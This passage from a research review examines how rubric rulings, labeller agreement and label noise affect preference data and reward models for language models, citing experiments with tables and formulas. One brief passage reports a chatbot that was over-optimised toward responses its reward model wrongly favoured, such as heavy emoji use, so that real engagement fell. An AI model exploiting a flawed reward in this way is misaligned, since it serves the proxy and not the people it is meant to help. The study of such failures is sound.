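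These scores come from GPT-3.5-era models, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more lasting problem is that the result only names a defect, and a rubric's owner who learns that it has an "ambiguous definition" still needs an example to rule on.

In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) went further and had models rewrite the guidelines. The task was to mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. A model labelled ten abstracts using the existing guidelines, and software compared its labels with the correct ones. The model then explained the most common type of error and added a general rule, with exceptions, to the guidelines. The process repeated until the labels stopped improving.

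On 100 new abstracts, revising the guidelines raised the F1 score by about 0.01 to 0.03, usually much less than supplying the original guidelines had. For GPT-5 on the disease dataset, the score was 0.46 with a simple prompt, 0.73 with the original guidelines and 0.76 after revision. The gains from revision were statistically significant on all three datasets for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek. A full set of revisions cost between a few cents and about four dollars.

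The revisions could also cause new errors. One rule required the model to label medical conditions that appear in lists of symptoms. It cut one kind of omission from seven cases to one in the ten abstracts, but produced a wrong label in a sentence about copper building up in the organs. An owner who adds a ruling should recheck some pairs that labellers were already getting right.

This procedure needs correct labels from the start. Kim and colleagues had them because experts had already labelled the abstracts. In a preference project, the owner would have to label the pairs first, and could simply rule on the difficult ones then. The model would help turn those rulings into general rules, but the owner would still have to decide what they want.

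Models can also produce the difficult cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that labellers have considerable discretion when their principles conflict or leave something open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched on a large scale for such conflicts in model specifications, which set out how a company wants its models to behave. The team included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab.

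The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "national sovereignty" and "diplomatic cooperation". They sampled 150,000 pairs of values and had language models write requests that brought the two into conflict. In one request, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. They also created versions in which the user already leaned towards one value. They ended up with more than 410,000 requests and selected about 300,000 that were reasonably different from each other.

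Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote descriptions of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched each real answer to the closest description. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation (SD) of the twelve scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure:

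D = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

They counted disagreement as high if D was at least 1.5. For example, D is 1.5 if half the models score 2 and the other half score 5. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

To find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification, the researchers tested five OpenAI models against the specification OpenAI had published. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judged whether each answer complied, and the majority verdict was used. o3 was also one of the five models tested.

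| Result for 1,000 requests | Random requests | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one answer failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five answers failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When five quite different answers all break the rules, the researchers treat it as a warning sign that there may be no answer that satisfies them. Among requests that divided OpenAI's models, all five answers failed in 9.7% of cases when disagreement was high and 0.7% when it was low. The researchers also read examples and found principles that contradicted each other.

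Disagreement between models is therefore a useful but rough filter. For about 95% of the requests in the last column, at least one answer complied. The results also depend heavily on the judges, whose Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%. Much of the disagreement between judges came from different readings of the same principles, so an owner could also flag cases where the judges disagree.

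For preference labels, the 17.9% may be the more interesting figure. In those cases, the five models gave very different but acceptable answers. A company can accept that in a specification, which mainly has to rule out bad behaviour. A labelling rubric has to help people choose between two acceptable answers, so the same wording would leave more cases undecided.

This approach suits pairs of responses because each request comes with twelve answers. If one answer scores 2 on a value and another scores 5, the owner has a pair to rule on and a description of how the two differ. But reading 70,000 pairs at four minutes each would take about 4,700 hours, so someone would have to group similar cases first, as *Co-DETECT* did. The researchers also designed the requests to cause conflict, so the percentages don't show how often gaps arise in ordinary use. And the experiment looked for gaps but didn't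 test whether filling them improves labels.

### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of flagging ambiguous preference pairs before labelling. The closest work is an experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that gave labellers extra guidance for each pair. Before each pair was labelled, language models recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what qualities the user would want. They also wrote a short guideline for that pair. The researchers then trained reward models on labels made with different amounts of help.

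| What labellers had | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| The same, with the models' notes and guideline | 72.1 |
| The same, with search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol | 74.2 |

The notes and guidelines added 0.7 points. However, each row with new labels used a different set of pairs, and the researchers had found in advance that the sets could differ by up to 0.6 points. Most of the gain could therefore come from differences between the sets. The last step added 2.1 points, which is more convincing, but search engines and AI assistants mainly help with difficult pairs, not ambiguous ones.

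The experiment also left out the main part of the method, since no owner ruled on anything. The team prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded any pair the labellers couldn't decide on. That keeps unclear labels out of the training data, but the reward model doesn't learn what the owner would have wanted in those pairs.

A proper trial would recruit several owners, each with a draft rubric and recent responses from a model in training. Each owner would be randomly assigned one of three ways to revise the draft: rereading it alone, ruling on randomly chosen pairs, or ruling on pairs that labellers had flagged. All owners would have the same amount of time. Comparing the third group with the first two would show whether flagging adds anything beyond a second look or a few extra examples, which the dog experiment only partly tested. Each owner should use only one method,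 because seeing the flagged pairs would affect any later revision.

New labellers would then judge the same test pairs using either an owner's draft or its revision, again assigned at random. Comparing each revision with its own draft would account for some owners writing better rubrics than others. The test should include responses from a later version of the model to find out how quickly the rulings go out of date.

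The owners would label the test pairs twice, before and after revising the rubric, without seeing anyone else's answers. Their second set of labels would serve as the intended answers. Comparing the two sets would show how far the owners had changed their minds, since a ruling can change the intent as well as explain it. The researchers would separately report how well labellers agreed with each other, how well their labels matched the intended answers, and how good the resulting reward models were.

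The overall gain in accuracy may be small even if rulings work well. It equals the share of pairs that the rulings affect multiplied by the improvement on those pairs. If rulings affect 20% of pairs and raise accuracy on them from 50% to 80%, overall accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. The trial should therefore include extra ambiguous pairs and report results for them separately.

The trial would need about 1,250 independent labels for each version of the rubric to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%. But labels from the same person aren't independent. If each labeller judged 50 pairs and the intraclass correlation between one person's labels was 0.05, each version would need 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, times as many labels, which is about 4,300 labels from 86 people. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair that the Skywork team estimates for its own labelling, each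 version would cost between $430 and $3,000. Differences between owners would raise these numbers further.

Testing the reward model would take more data. The first reward model in the Reddit project was trained on about 10,800 comparisons, and collecting that many would cost roughly $1,100 to $7,600 per version at the same rates. The owners' time could be a bigger obstacle, since labelling 300 test pairs twice would take each of them about 40 hours. A team could begin by measuring agreement and accuracy to intent, and pay for the reward models only if accuracy improves.

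## Whether higher agreement makes labels and reward models better

Agreement is the easiest of the three outcomes to measure because it requires no answers from the task owner. It is a good enough stand-in for the other two if labellers make their mistakes independently, but a gap in a rubric can lead most of them to make the same mistake.

### How agreement and accuracy can diverge

Suppose two labellers compare the same pairs of responses and can't mark ties. Each independently picks the response the owner would pick with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

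agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.9, agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. By the same formula, the 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's labellers would mean that each was right about 84% of the time.

But a p of 0.1 also gives an agreement of 0.82, since labellers who are nearly always wrong agree as often as labellers who are nearly always right. Suppose everyone misreads the same fifth of the pairs, so that p is 0.1 for those pairs and 0.9 for the rest. Agreement is still 0.82, but accuracy to intent is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, instead of the 0.9 it would be if p were 0.9 for every pair.

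The same arithmetic applies when someone clarifies a rubric. Suppose the rubric doesn't settle a fifth of the pairs, and labellers choose at random between the two responses in each. Suppose also that after the clarification, they follow the new wording as reliably as they follow the rest of the rubric.

| The unclear fifth of pairs | Agreement | Accuracy to intent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clarification | 0.76 | 0.82 |
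| After one that matches the owner's intent | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| After one that contradicts it | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Agreement rises by six points either way, while accuracy rises or falls by eight.

A correct ruling can even lower agreement. If everyone has been misreading those pairs and only half the labellers notice the ruling, accuracy rises from 0.74 to 0.82 but agreement drops from 0.82 to 0.76. Something similar probably happened with the wolves and foxes in the dog study, where most workers were wrong at first. Tags raised accuracy from 14.8% to 74.1%, which implies that agreement between two workers fell from about 75% to 62%. A team that kept only rulings that raised agreement would have discarded the one on wolves and foxes.

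### Random and shared mistakes in a reward model

Random mistakes do limited damage to a reward model. Suppose labellers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but a slip reverses each recorded label with probability e. A record then favours response A if the labeller chose A and made no slip, or chose B and did. Adding the two probabilities gives:

P(record favours A) = e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

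*ROPO* (2024) derives the same expression for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. As long as e is below one half, the better response still wins more often than it loses, so the ranking stays the same. But the differences between responses shrink, and large differences shrink the most.

| Labels reversed | Learned gap if the true gap is 1 | Learned gap if the true gap is 3 | Labels needed near a tie |
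|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 2.8× |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 25× |

The last column follows from the formula. Near a tie, a small change in the true gap moves the recorded share 1 − 2e times as much as it would with clean labels, while the random variation in that share stays about the same. The information in each label therefore falls to (1 − 2e)² of its clean-label value. With 20% of labels reversed, that is 0.36, so a team needs about 2.8 times as many labels to measure the gap equally well.

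*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real reversal rates between 5% and 20%, which would mean collecting 1.2 to 2.8 times as many labels. It also describes a correction to the training penalty for developers who know the rate. The correction undoes the shrinkage but can't restore the lost information, and it fails completely when half the labels are reversed.

Experiments with artificial noise are consistent with this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced training labels with random ones and scored the resulting models on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half and 0.532 with all of them, where guessing would give 0.5. Between a quarter and a half, scores on safety questions barely changed (0.885 and 0.878), while scores on harder chat and reasoning questions fell more.

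*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated labels, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer. The results still followed the trend that the researchers' theory predicted, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that the noise would average out with more comparisons.

Misread instructions are different because they cause mistakes on the same pairs. Suppose the owner wants short answers, but some labellers take "complete" to mean long. When the owner prefers the short response A by a gap of 1, those labellers prefer B by the same amount. If a share m of labellers reads the rubric this way, the formula above still holds for such pairs, with m in place of e.

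The difference is that m can easily reach one half. When it does, the model learns that the two responses are equally good, even if the owner has a strong preference. Above one half, the model learns the reverse order. If 80% of labellers misread the rubric, A wins only 36% of the time. As with majority votes, more labels then only make the wrong answer look more certain.

The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do. If 20% of labels are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly, every pair keeps its correct order, but if the same number of mistakes falls on one fifth of the pairs, every pair in that fifth is reversed. A reward model also generalises, so it may learn to favour length in pairs that no labeller saw.

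Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about labellers who work under stress. They point out that averaging labels won't remove the effects of stress if stress pushes judgements in the same direction, even if labellers don't influence each other. Their paper proposes a hypothesis and ways to test it, but contains no evidence that stress changes preference labels. The argument is easier to accept for a misread rubric, since everyone on a project reads the same text.

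*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trained Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two scores. The model therefore can't separate scattered mistakes from shared ones. The paper's alternative predicts both an average score and a spread for each response. Comparisons alone can't determine the two, because doubling every score and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the method adds rough quality ratings of single responses, such as good, normal or bad. This helps a developer find responses on which opinions vary, but a misreading that everyone shares would produce no spread.

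### An experiment that raised agreement without a ruling

The arithmetic shows that agreement can rise without accuracy improving, and this apparently happened in an October 2026 experiment. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether disagreement between language models could guide repairs to a rubric. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored responses from three datasets that people had already rated.

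| Dataset | What the models judged | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Four qualities of 400 news summaries | Average of three experts |
| HealthBench | Whether 1,000 medical responses met a criterion | Majority of physicians |
| USR | Six qualities of 360 chat responses | Average of three people |

The researchers used the datasets' own rating guidelines as rubrics. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split them into clauses, except for HealthBench, which already had 34 separate criteria. The five judges applied every clause to a fifth of the material and explained their verdicts. The researchers counted how often pairs of judges disagreed on each clause and selected the most disputed clauses, up to five per quality and never more than half.

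The editor worked without human ratings. It rewrote each selected clause once, based on the items that had divided the judges and the judges' explanations. Where possible, it added examples on which all five judges had agreed.

Almost any edit might improve agreement, so the researchers included a control version of the rubrics. The same editor rewrote the 23 selected clauses in one version and 23 clauses drawn at random from the rest in the other. The judges then scored the remaining material with both versions and with the originals.

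The researchers fixed their hypotheses before running these tests. They counted a change in Krippendorff's alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original | Alpha, compared with random clauses | Match with human ratings, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
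| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Each dataset has its own measure of the match with human ratings, so the sizes in the last column can't be compared across datasets. The fall on HealthBench was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

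Rewriting the clauses chosen by judge disagreement raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646 on SummEval. Rewriting random clauses had almost no effect, so disagreement was evidently a good way to find wording that the judges read differently. But the judges did not agree more with the experts. On all three datasets, the targeted version matched people slightly less well than the version with random clauses rewritten, although every interval for the difference included zero.

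Han and Kim explain that the editor had no information about which reading the human raters had in mind. It could choose a sensible reading that all the judges would follow but that was wrong. In terms of the earlier example, some clarifications may have matched the intent and others contradicted it, leaving accuracy roughly unchanged.

In a trial run before the main experiment, two of the judges agreed on a wrong answer. A response should fail one HealthBench criterion if it asks the user follow-up questions, but both judges passed a response that contained only such questions. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response should fail and then recorded a pass, perhaps because the criterion is worded negatively. Comparing the two judges' labels would not have revealed the error.

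The results don't rule out a small benefit. The SummEval interval runs from a loss of 0.037 to an improvement of 0.021. The HealthBench edits affected only 15% of the test items and included no examples, so they could hardly have changed much. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may interpret the edited wording in similar ways.

The experts' ratings are also an imperfect measure of what the guidelines' owners wanted. The experts worked from the same ambiguous guidelines and may have interpreted them differently from each other. Where they did, the average of their three ratings might not match anyone's interpretation.

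Two limitations matter more for advance flagging. The judges were language models, whose disagreements may have different causes from people's. Also, nobody with authority decided what the disputed clauses meant, and someone who favours advance flagging can reply that this was the most important step. The WingIt experiment supports this reply, since accuracy there improved clearly only when the owner answered.

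Han and Kim similarly recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The experiment is evidence against clarifying a rubric without the owner, but they didn't test their recommendation, so how much a ruling would add remains open. A follow-up wouldn't cost much, since the owner would rule on only 23 clauses and the judges' evaluation calls in the original experiment cost $236.69.

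### Rubric changes that used human judgements

Other experiments gave the editor or the judges some information about what people wanted. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on student essays that people had already scored. The models scored all criteria at once, each one separately, or each one separately with extra context and three essays that people had scored. The researchers compared the results using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the essays in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

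| Word choice, one set of essays | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once | 0.439 | 0.527 |
| Each criterion separately | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| Separately, with context and scored essays | 0.554 | 0.507 |

For GPT-4o, most of the improvement came with the context and examples. These examples contained information about human judgements, unlike those in Han and Kim's experiment. That could explain why GPT-4o's judgements moved closer to people's. But Llama's moved further away on the same essays, so human examples don't always help.

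Examples helped even less when the models checked whether responses followed instructions. Asking each question separately raised GPT-4o's tau from 0.167 to 0.464, and adding examples raised it only to 0.471. These examples didn't answer the questions the model had to score, so they may have been little use. The people in both tasks had worked from the original rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether the changes would help human labellers.

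Selecting criteria with human preferences can improve accuracy while lowering agreement. In *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon used language models to extract general criteria from 1,000 human comparisons. The first version favoured criteria that often distinguished the two responses. Length often does, but in some datasets people prefer the longer response only about half the time. A second version kept only criteria on which people's preferred response usually scored higher.

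With the second set of criteria, model judges predicted 68.6% of people's choices on new pairs, up from 65.0%, while alpha between judges fell from 0.531 to 0.499. Alpha and accuracy also showed no clear link across rubrics from five other methods. The rubric with the lowest alpha, 0.319, had the highest accuracy, 68.7%. Roy and colleagues conclude that "agreement is not validity". However, they measure accuracy against human choices, so a judge that repeated a misreading common among those people would be scored as correct.

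*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to favour agreement. Its method chooses criteria without human labels, by dropping those on which model judges often disagree. On a set of legal tasks, this raised the judges' kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

Across the legal criteria, though, how consistently judges applied a criterion correlated only weakly with how well they matched people (0.127). The judges also remained more lenient, marking criteria as met 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for people.

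Dropping criteria also changes what a rubric measures. On one group of financial tasks, the strictest setting kept 286 of 624 criteria. That may be acceptable for ranking models on a benchmark, but a rubric owner who cares about a disputed criterion needs a clearer version of it.

### Reward models trained on cleaner labels

Without a trial of rulings themselves, two projects give some idea of which labelling mistakes matter to a reward model.

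The experiments with wrong labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* are more informative than its test of guidelines for each pair. In a test on an early dataset of 16 million pairs, training on 12 million extra pairs with unchecked labels did not improve on the starting model. But about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

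The team also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in pairs that had failed its checks, then reused those pairs. In the final version, adding them raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Random labels would still be random after swapping and would have taught the model nothing. The improvement suggests that most of the original labels were the wrong way round, which is what the formula predicts when e is above one half.

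In a smaller experiment, filtering the extra pairs with language models alone added only 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3. But most pairs in the full dataset had never been labelled by people, so unclear instructions for human labellers probably weren't the main reason some pairs were reversed. The experiments show that removing or correcting systematic mistakes can improve a reward model, whatever caused them.

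Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tested something closer to agreement. They worked on Meta's chatbots that play invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three labellers compared each pair of responses. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs with unanimous labels, every label including contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair.

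They tried two kinds of model. One scored each response separately, as an ordinary reward model does, and the other read both responses and picked a winner. The table gives the percentage of test labels that each predicted correctly.

| Training labels | Separate scores, unanimous test pairs | Separate scores, random test labels | Picks a winner, unanimous test pairs | Picks a winner, random test labels |
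|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.84 | 59.01 | 67.08 | 59.10 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.86 | 59.02 | 72.87 | 60.60 |
| All labels | 70.59 | 58.94 | 72.08 | 61.50 |
| One random label per pair | 70.96 | 60.18 | 72.50 | 60.70 |

On unanimous test pairs, training improved results by 4 to 6 points, but the choice of training labels changed them by less than a point. The paper reports no margins of error, so the small differences may be due to chance. Removing all visible disagreement from the training data evidently did little to improve the reward model.

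One reason may be that the filter removes useful pairs along with bad labels. If each labeller independently picked the intended response 70% of the time, all three would agree on 37% of pairs. About 93% of the remaining labels would be correct, but the model would have far fewer pairs to learn from. The noise in the other two versions could also average out, as the formula for random reversals predicts.

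The second and fourth columns show that the trained models looked little better than the untrained ones when the test labels were noisy. Wrong test labels hide real improvements, so a team that tests rulings this way could miss a benefit. Unanimous test pairs are better, but if all three labellers misread an instruction, the training data and the test will contain the same mistake, and a model will score higher for learning it.

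The task also limits what the experiment can show about rubrics. Labellers judged which response was more engaging, a question that may have no intended answer beyond what people like. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

The two projects removed different kinds of mistake, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much clean labels matter. Skywork's checks found labels that were mostly reversed, whereas Meta's filter removed pairs on which individual labellers differed. This fits the idea that shared mistakes do more harm than scattered ones, but the evidence is only suggestive because the projects also differed in their tasks, label sources and tests.

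This implies that ruling on a flagged case before labelling helps most when the majority would otherwise choose the wrong response, or when labellers would split evenly and the model would learn nothing from the pair. But the misreadings that most need correcting may get few flags, because labellers who all interpret an instruction the same way have little reason to think it unclear.

A higher reward-model score doesn't guarantee a better chatbot either. According to the reward model, version 12 of Meta's chatbot beat its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, an unusually high figure. It won on only 43.7% of internal prompts, and the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in a live test. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the chatbot too far towards responses that the reward model wrongly favoured. The chatbot had also begun to use far more emoji.

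The team then changed both the labelling guidelines and the mix of data, and later versions used fewer emoji, but nobody separated the effects of the two changes. Flagging ambiguous pairs earlier might have prompted a rule on emoji before training, or it might have missed the problem. A labeller who compares two messages may see nothing wrong with an emoji in one of them, because emoji are a problem only when the chatbot uses them everywhere.

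## Whether the gain holds for expert contractors

Most of the evidence that rulings improve labels comes from anonymous crowd workers judging simple items, but companies that train reward models increasingly hire lawyers, doctors and programmers. A ruling helps most when labellers would otherwise make the same mistake. Whether experts' labels also improve therefore depends on how often experts misjudge what the task owner wants and whether they follow rulings.

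### Two arguments about experts

The argument for a smaller gain has four premises:

- A ruling raises accuracy only on cases that labellers would otherwise get wrong.
- Experts share training and professional conventions, so they fill many gaps in a rubric in the same way, and often in the way the owner wants.
- Experts make fewer mistakes from ignorance, so extra instructions have fewer mistakes to prevent.
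- Some experts will trust their own judgement over a ruling they think is wrong.

The argument for an equal or larger gain also has four:

- By definition, expertise alone can't settle an ambiguous case.
- Experts notice subtle gaps that other people would miss.
- Contractors can stay on a project for months, so they can apply each ruling many times.
- Revising instructions after a trial began with trained labellers. The Linguistic Data Consortium already worked this way when Pradhan and colleagues adapted the idea for crowd workers.

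The premise about ignorance gives little support to the first argument. Rulings mainly resolve ambiguity, so if experts make fewer mistakes of other kinds, the gain from rulings stays the same and becomes easier to detect. The exception is a ruling that supplies a fact, such as the maximum height of a doorstep in the wheelchair study.

The definition of an ambiguous case also doesn't establish that the gain holds for experts, because they may guess the right answer even when the rubric doesn't give it. When nearly all of Pradhan's workers guessed that a "toy dog" was a plaything, rulings added less than a point. The Consortium's practice suggests that experienced teams find revision worthwhile, but it doesn't show that experts gain more from it than crowd workers do.

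With some invented numbers, it is easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the rubric doesn't settle 20% of pairs.

| Labellers | Correct on those pairs before a ruling | After a ruling | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who guess at random | 50% | 80% | 6 points |
| Experts whose conventions match the owner's wishes | 80% | 90% | 2 points |
| Experts whose conventions conflict with the owner's wishes | 20% | 90% | 14 points |
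| The same experts, if most of them ignore the ruling | 20% | 40% | 4 points |

Experts' shared conventions can therefore make the gain much smaller or much larger. These conventions are likely to conflict with a company's intent whenever the company wants something the profession discourages. For example, lawyers learn to include every caveat, so they may all prefer a long answer that the company considers too cautious. They would then agree with each other but be wrong about what the company wants.

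Some indirect evidence suggests that experts don't always judge by the stated criteria. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts scored long AI-written answers on separate qualities and also ranked them overall. Some experts' rankings matched their own scores much better than others' did. The separate qualities may have left out something the experts cared about, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored the instructions. But a rubric owner who decides how to apply one criterion can't assume that every expert's overall choice will change to match.

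### Experts and other labellers on the same items

James writes that experts can apply specialised concepts consistently and resolve ambiguities that others may misinterpret, although experts still vary in fields such as medical imaging. If this is also true of preference labels, experts should agree with each other more than crowd workers do.

MultiPref, the dataset Jha used to compare experts and crowd workers, allows a direct test of whether the gain holds for experts. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, its experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. Jha reports how often the two experts on a pair agreed, but not how often the two crowd workers did.

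The crowd workers' agreement rate can be roughly estimated, however. The experts agreed on 49.9% of pairs, and both groups agreed internally on 27.6%. If the two groups' agreement had been unrelated, the crowd workers would have agreed on 27.6 / 49.9, or about 55%. Some pairs are easier for everyone, which lowers the estimate to about 50% if the correlation between the groups' agreement is 0.1, and to about 45% if it is 0.2. On any of these estimates, the experts don't seem to have agreed with each other much more than the crowd workers did.

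Jha also analysed MT-Bench, an older benchmark that compares chatbots. Its authors and outside experts had labelled some of the same items. The authors are the closest thing to a task owner in any of these comparisons, so checking the experts' labels against theirs gives a rough measure of how accurately the experts followed the task's intent.

In a third comparison, reported in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups judge 209 pairs of responses on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and other subjects. One group was made up of highly educated in-house labellers with several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public.

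| Groups compared | Items | Different label | Opposite winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and crowd workers (MultiPref) | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| Experts and the benchmark's authors (MT-Bench) | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |
| Trained in-house labellers and public hires (Yan) | 209 | 30% | 4.5% |

The first two rows include only items on which the labellers within each group agreed. Those items are probably easier than average, so the groups may differ more on the rest. Yan and colleagues don't report how often labellers agreed within each group, so the 30% could reflect different standards between the groups or ordinary inconsistency among labellers.

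In all three comparisons, most differences arose because one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner, so a clear rule on ties might remove many of them. A reward model would probably benefit less than the figures suggest, because calling a slight preference a tie does less harm than choosing the wrong winner.

The MT-Bench result is the most relevant to rulings. Even when the experts agreed among themselves, their label differed from the authors' on three items in ten. Experts can evidently share a view that differs from the owner's, as in the third row of the invented example. The comparison doesn't show whether better instructions would have closed the gap, because the authors may have had different tastes.

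*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts come to agree as they gain experience. In the study, 25 people read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and labelled which of 20 techniques that person used. Ten of the 25 were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each participant labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again.

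The experts agreed with each other more than the other labellers did, but their agreement hardly rose over a month of work. Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.383 to 0.405 for the experts and from 0.290 to 0.286 for everyone else. The experts did list more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, averaging 2.28 at first and 3.27 at the end, while the other groups' average barely changed.

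The researchers held a question-and-answer session after the first round but avoided discussing any of the dialogues, so nobody received rulings on particular cases. Staying on a project for months helps contractors apply rulings, but the study suggests that experience alone may not teach them how the owner wants a disputed case labelled.

### What divided physicians

If experts still disagree, gaps in the instructions may be the reason. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether an AI's medical response met a particular criterion. The judgements covered 34 criteria and 29,511 combinations of prompt, response and criterion, most of which two physicians judged. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

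Unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the main reason physicians disagreed. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in their judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether a response passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the measure. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much.

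That conclusion is too strong. The criterion's share of the variance is small partly because physicians either disagree about a case or they don't, so most of the variance would remain even if the criterion strongly affected the risk of disagreement. Suppose physicians disagreed on 14% of cases for half the criteria and 31% for the other half. The criterion would explain only about 4% of the variance, although the second half would produce more than twice as many disagreements.

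A criterion's average is also a poor guide to individual ambiguous cases, because the same criterion can be clear for most responses and unclear for a few. In this analysis, such cases are part of the large unexplained remainder. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that much of it comes from particular combinations of response and criterion.

The most useful results concern uncertainty in the users' prompts. In a separate process, a group of physicians had tagged some prompts by whether they contained uncertainty that more information could remove.

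| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1.00 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians were no more likely to disagree when there was no clear medical answer, perhaps because doctors are used to judging advice given under uncertainty. They disagreed much more often when the user had left something out or phrased the question unclearly.

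The tags explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, but that figure understates their effect. If disagreement in the last group fell to 13.2%, the physicians would disagree on 13.3% of all the tagged cases instead of 19.2%. That would remove nearly a third of their disagreements, assuming the missing information caused them.

Clearer criteria can't supply that information. If a user asks about a painkiller without mentioning that she is pregnant, the physician can't learn it from a reworded criterion. The project could drop the prompt or add the missing detail. But an owner can still rule on what a good response does when the detail is missing, for example that asking about pregnancy is better than assuming the user isn't pregnant. Such rulings may be useful, because disagreement was most common (30.0%) in the category about seeking context.

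Borgohain and Mariathas propose that physicians flag combinations of response and criterion that have missing context or ambiguous phrasing. This is close to flagging ambiguous cases in advance, although they propose it to study disagreement, not to revise the criteria. People may need to do the flagging, because a model using features such as response length was only slightly better than chance at predicting disagreement (0.58, where 0.5 is guessing), and models using numerical representations of the text were no better than chance.

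The data can't show how many disagreements were slips, because no physician judged the same case twice. The physicians also checked single responses against fairly specific criteria, which leaves less room for professional judgement than choosing between two responses or using a broad rating scale.

### Three psychiatrists and a gap in their rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, used rating scales of that kind. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

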